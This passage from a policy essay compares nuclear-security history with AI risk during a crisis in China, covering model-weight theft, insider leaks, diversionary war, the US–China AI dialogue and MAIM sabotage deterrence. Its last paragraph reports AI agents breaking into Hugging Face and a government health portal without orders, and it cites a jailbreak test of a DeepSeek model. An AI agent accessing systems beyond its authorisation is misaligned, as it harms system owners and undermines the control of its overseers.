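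These totals overstate what the money achieved, since arms treaties would have required Russia to scrap many of the missiles anyway. They also don't measure how many thefts the programme prevented. But the programme made it much easier for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their weapons, and it paid for fences, alarms and better records of nuclear material at places like Smirnov's plant.

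The scientists were a separate problem. Late in 1992, Russian officials stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. Starting in 1994, it paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv. By around 2010, the Moscow centre had committed more than $800 million to projects involving about 70,000 people, or less than $12,000 per person over 16 years.

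The best evidence that Western grants discouraged Russian scientists from working for hostile states comes from a survey of 602 scientists by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But the grants may have gone to people who were less tempted to begin with, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone took such a job. Some of the money also went to people it wasn't meant for. In 2007 American government auditors reviewed projects in a similar Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any weapons experience.

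Unlike the missile specialists at the Moscow airport, AI researchers fleeing a crisis in China would have respectable employers in California, London and Singapore competing to hire them. Few would need to work for a criminal gang or a sanctioned state, so the main effect of their leaving would probably be to spread Chinese methods to other leading laboratories.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

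Pakistan had two moments when nobody was clearly in charge of its nuclear programme. In August 1988 a plane crash killed President Zia-ul-Haq and several of his top generals. Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civil servant who had helped run the nuclear programme since the 1970s, became president and kept it going. In July 1993 he and the prime minister resigned after a power struggle. Before leaving, he gave the programme's secret files to the head of the army, and the army has dominated the programme ever since.

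Feroz Hassan Khan, the retired Pakistani general who wrote this chapter, says the country was never in danger of losing control of its weapons. He credits the army's organisation and broad agreement among politicians that Pakistan needed the bomb. He helped build the system he describes, so he has reason to defend it. Bunn is less reassured, because militants have attacked Pakistan's army headquarters and a major naval base, apparently with inside help.

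The worst known spread of nuclear weapons technology came from Pakistan while its government was functioning. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, had brought centrifuge designs home from a job in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment project and built a network of foreign suppliers for it. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and British intelligence had been watching the network, and in October 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be stopped. Khan confessed on television the following February. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned Khan, who later said he had been a scapegoat.

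Feroz Khan explains how A. Q. Khan was able to sell Pakistan's nuclear technology abroad. The nuclear project needed secrecy and foreign parts, so the government gave A. Q. Khan money and let him move goods without the usual checks. Through the 1990s the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power, and no single authority supervised him. Unstable civilian politics in those years probably helped him. Still, the state never came near collapse, and the army was strong throughout. Some people doubt that he could have sold so much without any generals knowing.

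Khan's network supplied Libya with centrifuge parts and a warhead design of Chinese origin. It also turned two more advanced designs into computer files. Swiss investigators later found such files on computers belonging to some of Khan's partners. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

### Weights are easier to steal than chips

Model weights present the same problem as those files. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the best open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to another country that no copies remained. By contrast, when Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia, officials from both countries could check each one's serial number. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants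 governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, but the point about copies doesn't depend on that view.

Copying one terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team more time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of a stricter security standard, but said the standard was not meant to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory and estimates that protection against the best-equipped states would take at least five years to develop. A patient insider could also take a little at a time, as Smirnov did, but the laboratory, unlike his plant, would have nothing missing afterwards.

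Model weights have already leaked without any crisis. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. The next year an employee of one of Mistral AI's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model.

Chips are much harder to spread. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, while a few are enough to run it. A thief with a copy of the weights could use the model but could not train its successor. A province or army unit that broke away from a collapsing state would be more dangerous if it held a large data centre, because it would have the chips and perhaps the weights stored there. Even so, like Ukraine in 1992, it would have equipment that it could use for a while but not replace.

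Stolen weights also lose some of their value with time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years. A thief gets the model earlier, but others would soon be able to build something similar. This offers little reassurance to a government worried about cyberattacks next month, though it offers some to a company worried about its competitors.

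Many Chinese models are open-weight, so theft during a crisis in China would matter most for unreleased models and the few that companies keep private.

### Staff and governments under pressure

Smirnov had uranium but no buyer. An AI engineer with a copy of an unreleased model would probably find a buyer more easily, because criminals could start using the model at once. An engineer motivated by anger rather than money could publish it. Staff can also sell their passwords or take what they know to a new employer.

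A recent American case shows that an insider can steal AI technology with simple tools. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. He pasted the material into a notes program and saved it as new documents, which got past Google's checks for some time. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had a good salary in a stable country, and people whose pay had stopped or who feared arrest would probably be at least as tempted.

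Governments can also behave dangerously when they are afraid. Zhou sent the army into the Qinghai factory to protect it, and a government might take over an AI laboratory for the same reason. But a faction fighting for power could want the laboratory's models for surveillance, propaganda or cyberattacks on its opponents. Officials don't always need soldiers to coerce a laboratory. During its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force the company to cooperate.

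A frightened government might also tell a laboratory to skip safety tests, much as de Gaulle hurried the test at Reggan. China already requires companies to check public AI services for forbidden political content, and during unrest officials would presumably want more of those checks. They might have less patience with tests of whether a model can hack or help make biological weapons, which take time and don't help reduce the unrest.

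Chinese laboratories seem to do little safety work even in normal times. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That December, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba safety grades in the D range, but it gave xAI and Meta similar grades, and no company scored above C+. In July 2025, in a sign of improvement, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the most serious risks. We cannot infer from this evidence how any laboratory would behave in a crisis.

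### When disorder stops dangerous work

Disorder can also make the world safer by stopping dangerous work. In Kulacki's account, managers feared that Red Guards would seize the train carrying the warhead in 1966. Had that happened, no live warhead would have flown over Chinese towns that October. In Kazakhstan, local protests forced the army to cut back testing at the main Soviet nuclear test site, which would have been hard to imagine under a stronger Soviet government. Kazakhstan then closed the site on 29 August 1991, eight days after the Moscow coup failed.

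A bad scare can also improve security, as the violence in Baku did. Bunn finds that nuclear security in the United States usually improved after a shock, such as the 1972 Munich Olympics attack or the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then weakened again as people relaxed.

A crisis would probably interrupt the training of new AI models more than the use of existing ones, which needs far fewer chips and people. Disorder would therefore tend to reduce the danger from future models but increase the danger from existing ones. A country whose best models are already free to download has less to lose through theft, so a crisis there might well reduce the danger overall. The risk is greater where companies hold powerful models that they have judged too dangerous to release, and most known examples are currently American.

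## Does trouble at home make a state more aggressive or easier to deal with?

A government in a domestic crisis might start a quarrel abroad to win back support, or make concessions to its rivals so that it can concentrate on its own problems. A crisis in China could therefore lead to a confrontation over Taiwan, or to an agreement limiting the most dangerous AI models.

### Picking a fight abroad

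According to the theory of diversionary conflict, leaders in trouble at home start or escalate disputes with other countries to distract the public. A foreign enemy can unite a divided country, and a leader who expects to lose power anyway risks little by gambling on a victory.

Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims, is the standard but doubtful example of a government starting a war to distract from trouble at home. On 30 March, during a deep recession, police in Buenos Aires broke up a large protest against the military government. Argentina invaded three days later, and crowds cheered. It lost the war in June, and its president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, fell from power within days. However, the generals had planned to invade later in the year, and the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel argues in *The Limits of Diversion* (2010)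 that fear of British reinforcements explains the timing better than the protests do.

Statistical tests of the theory have produced conflicting results. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job examined each quarter from 1949 to 1976 and found that domestic politics helped predict when American presidents used force (*The President and the Political Use of Force*, 1986). James Meernik and Peter Waterman looked instead at crises in which a president could have used force, and found almost no link between domestic politics and the use of force (*The Myth of the Diversionary Use of Force by American Presidents*, 1996). Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders who were more likely to lose office were less likely to start an international crisis, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts (*Peace through Insecurity*, 2003).

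The results are mixed partly because researchers measure trouble in different ways. A fall in the polls, a rise in unemployment and an armed rebellion call for different responses, and a government can often deal with them more cheaply through police or public spending than through war. Other countries that see a leader needs an enemy may also avoid giving him an excuse, so there is no dispute to appear in the data. Fear of war can also frighten investors and cause a recession, which later looks like a cause of the war.

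Christopher Gelpi's *Democratic Diversions* (1997) found that democracies were more likely to use force abroad when they had unrest at home, whereas autocracies usually repressed the unrest. If that is right, unrest is more likely to lead to the use of force abroad in the United States than in China. Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied China's military disputes from 1949 to 1992, found little sign that domestic unrest made them more likely.

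### China's border deals

In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel argues that trouble at home has often made China easier to deal with. He counts 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China offered a substantial compromise in 17 of them and usually received less than half of the disputed land.

| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled |
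|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Fravel explains this by comparing a government's options in a dispute over land. It can threaten or use force, which might lead to a damaging defeat. It can offer a compromise, which might look weak at home. Or it can repeat its claim and wait, which is usually safest. A rebellion near the border makes waiting more dangerous, because the neighbour can shelter or arm the rebels. The government then has a reason to give up some land if the neighbour will close the border, hand over rebel leaders or recognise its rule over the region. Protests far from any border can have a similar effect, because the government wants more trade and fewer foreign distractions.

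China made many of its offers to compromise over disputed territory during or after four periods of insecurity at home: the 1959 revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the 1989 Tiananmen protests and separatist violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s. After the Tibetan revolt, for example, China settled its border with Nepal and kept only 6% of the disputed land. Under a later agreement with Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, China received about 22%.

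The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 might also explain the timing of the later deals. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan became independent that year, and as small new states they had their own reasons to settle with China, so the agreements might have happened even if Xinjiang had been calm.

India is a more important exception. In 1960 China offered to settle for 26% of the disputed land, and India refused. In October 1962 China attacked India while still recovering from the famine. Fravel's later book, *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), argues that Chinese leaders thought India was trying to take advantage of their weakness. So the same insecurity led China to make concessions to neighbours who could help it and to fight one that seemed to be exploiting its troubles.

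### If China falls further behind in AI

A limit on the most capable models would restrict the United States as well as China. A Chinese government that expected to fall further behind would therefore give up less by accepting such a limit, and it would save money it needed elsewhere. It may not see much reason to accept one now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. A serious setback could weaken that belief, but it would also give Washington less reason to accept limits on its own companies.

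Whether Beijing would bargain over AI depends largely on what it wants AI for. If it mainly wants AI in its factories, it could trade away some frontier development for chips or lower tariffs, much as it traded land for help against rebels. If it comes to see superintelligence as necessary for the government's survival, it could treat it more like Taiwan, over which it has never offered a compromise.

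Falling behind a rival can also make a state more likely to use force. Fravel (2007), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, finds that declines in China's bargaining power explain most of its uses of force in territorial disputes. This power depends on how much of the disputed land each side holds and what forces it can use there. Leaders who expect their position to get worse have a reason to act before it does. A crisis that set back Chinese AI could encourage compromise by making the government less secure at home, but it could also encourage the use of force by weakening China against the United States.

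China could strike first by launching a cyberattack on American data centres or by releasing an unsafe AI system of its own. If it were behind, though, stealing a model would help it more than damaging one. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing the race. The argument depends on the winner's advantage being almost permanent. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that artificial general intelligence would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If he is right, China could lose the race and still deter an invasion. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that leaders could act on a mistaken belief that their deterrent was about to fail.

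American laboratories depend on Taiwan's chip factories, so an attack on the island would hurt them at least as much as Chinese laboratories. The Chinese government might fear that disruption less if it were losing the AI race than if it were winning. But attacking Taiwan to slow American AI would risk a war with the United States, and China's reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than the AI race.

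TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes how such an escalation could start. In a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in Paris played the governments and companies in a race to artificial general intelligence. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. By the end of the game, a powerful model had killed everyone after one team released it without knowing whether it was safe.

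The exercise shows how the argument works, but it is not evidence that an invasion would follow, because the moderator set the odds and the rules assume that very powerful AI is near and dangerous. The exercise's creators admit that it is a flawed way to predict the future. The real American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies came out days before President Trump visited Shenzhen in November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi Jinping hugged Trump at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

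### Can an unstable government keep an agreement?

A leader who expects to lose power soon has less reason to keep a promise. Suppose that an agreement is worth *b* to a leader each year, that cheating brings a single gain of *g* and ends the agreement, and that the leader has a probability *p* of still being in power the next year. A leader who cares only about years in power does better by keeping the agreement when

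*g* ≤ *b* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

A leader with a 90% chance of staying in power each year would keep an agreement unless breaking it brought a gain worth more than nine years of the agreement's benefits. With a 50% chance, a gain worth more than one year of benefits would be enough to make the leader break it. An unstable government may also be unable to enforce an agreement it wants to keep, for example if provinces protect their own data centres.

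The Soviet Union's last arms treaty nevertheless survived the country's collapse. Mikhail Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year. In May 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to take over the Soviet obligations under the treaty, which came into force in 1994.

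Fear of a Soviet collapse hastened some cooperation. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, partly to encourage Gorbachev to do the same while he still could. Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later.

Stable governments also break or abandon agreements. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons in 1972. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after a change of president, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. An AI agreement would be easier to break unnoticed than a nuclear arms treaty such as START, because inspectors could count missiles but would find it hard to tell what a data centre was being used to train.

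### The US–China AI dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in America, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, they announced that they would hold another round and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement says "AI".

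US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

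VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work. In its account of the talks, China says only that AI should stay under human control and doesn't mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

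The US and Chinese governments scheduled the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and prepared it through the trade talks. This link to trade could be a weakness, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and a new tariff war could interrupt the AI talks even if neither side objected to them.

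The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump, who is 80, and Xi, who is 73. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and Beijing blames the latest chip controls on divisions inside his administration. In a struggle over Xi's succession, Chinese officials might avoid their American contacts for fear that a rival would call them disloyal.

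Domestic trouble can also improve relations, much as Fravel's theory predicts. Trump's party lost seats in the November midterm elections, including in farming states. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* thinks a deal to sell China more farm goods could help Trump at home. If he needs that deal, he also has a reason to keep talking to Beijing about AI.

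The incident channel would be most useful in a crisis, which is also when it would be hardest to keep open. China suspended several military talks with the United States after a senior American politician visited Taiwan in August 2022. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Military contacts have since recovered, and the two countries met in Washington in early November 2026 to discuss crisis communications.

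Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably employ technical staff to exchange the reports. Triolo suggests existing AI safety institutions could provide those staff. In the United States that could mean CAISI, so another government shutdown could leave the channel without enough staff who understand the messages.

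### Would it help to cause the trouble?

A government that hopes for a crisis in a rival state might be tempted to encourage one by funding opposition groups, spreading rumours about leaders or supporting a coup. The best evidence on such operations is *Covert Regime Change* (2018) by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, which counts 64 secret American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The side that the United States backed came to power in 25 of them, or 39%.

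O'Rourke finds that the targeted countries were afterwards less likely to be democratic and more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing. They were also more likely to get into military disputes with the United States. Washington often chose countries that were already unstable, so some of them would have suffered anyway, but the record offers little evidence that a covert operation makes a rival friendlier.

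If a secret American operation in China had the same 39% chance of success, and success delayed Chinese AI by 3.6 months, the expected delay would be 0.39 × 3.6 = 1.4 months. The true figure would almost certainly be smaller, because most of O'Rourke's successes were in much weaker countries. Soviet police caught most of the agents the CIA parachuted into Ukraine and the Baltic republics after the Second World War. The CIA armed Tibetan guerrillas for about a decade from the late 1950s without weakening China's control of Tibet.

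The United States would have to weigh that small gain against the risk of Beijing discovering the covert operation, which would give Beijing a strong reason to end the AI dialogue and spend more on AI for its own defence. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, the increase in enmity could cancel any safety benefit from a longer lead. A successful operation could be even worse if it left several factions fighting over China's nuclear weapons and data centres.

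Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was not attempting regime change in China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Chinese officials have reason to doubt this. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Trump had authorised a secret CIA campaign on Chinese social media in 2019. Operatives used false identities to spread unflattering stories about Xi's government, and one former official said they wanted Chinese leaders "chasing ghosts".

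Waiting for a rival to have a crisis is unreliable, but it takes little effort and doesn't give the rival a new grievance. Trying to cause a crisis seems clearly worse.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A state could aim sabotage at a rival's AI programme instead of its government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

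The threatened measures start with spying on a project, then secretly interfering with its training runs. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computer systems that control the project's power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and agree on ways to inspect one another's projects.

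Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on how well sabotage works. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made Iran's uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. American officials claimed the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but several outside experts were sceptical, and Iran's total stock of enriched uranium kept growing. An AI laboratory with good backups might recover from a similar attack more quickly.

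Critics also doubt that states could see enough to use the threat safely. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, because what is visible from outside is a poor guide to what a laboratory has achieved. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that a rival may be too late if it acts only once AI systems have begun to improve themselves very quickly. He wants states to agree on limits that a project would reach earlier.

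Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. They have a point about large projects, which need thousands of workers and huge amounts of electricity. But deterrence is more dangerous when a state is unstable, because its leaders may be less able to control their own hackers, and a faction that wanted a foreign enemy could order an attack that the rest of the government opposed.

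### When an accident looks like an attack

In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 men. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, much of the press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war within about two months. Many historians now think a fire in the ship's coal store set off its ammunition. The United States had other reasons to fight Spain over Cuba, but the supposed attack made it much easier to win support for war.

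AI programmes have many accidents that a nervous government could mistake for sabotage. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly nearly eight times a day, mostly because of faulty hardware, but a careful saboteur would want the damage to look like hardware failure. Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that covert attacks are hard to trace, which weakens any threat to punish the attacker. This also makes it hard for an innocent country to prove that it did nothing.

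A domestic crisis makes a false accusation of sabotage more likely because more accidents happen. Suppose investigators wrongly blame a foreign state for 5% of serious accidents. With four such accidents in a quiet year, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 20 in a year of strikes and power cuts, it is about 64%. The error rate would probably rise too, because officials who have neglected maintenance would rather blame a saboteur than themselves, and a government facing protests may prefer a foreign culprit.

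The suspicion also has a long history in China. Fravel found studies in which Chinese military scholars worried that neighbouring states might stir up ethnic unrest. The CIA's help for the Tibetan guerrillas shows that such fears were sometimes correct. If the United States publicly adopted a policy of sabotaging dangerous AI projects, Chinese investigators would have even more reason to suspect the United States whenever a large training run failed.

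AI agents could cause a new kind of misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being ordered to, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company during a period of unrest, Beijing might well take it for an attack by the US government. Triolo thinks a break-in by an agent in either country would be a likely reason to use the new incident channel. A prompt American warning could prevent a dangerous response if somebody in Beijing was still answering and believed it.
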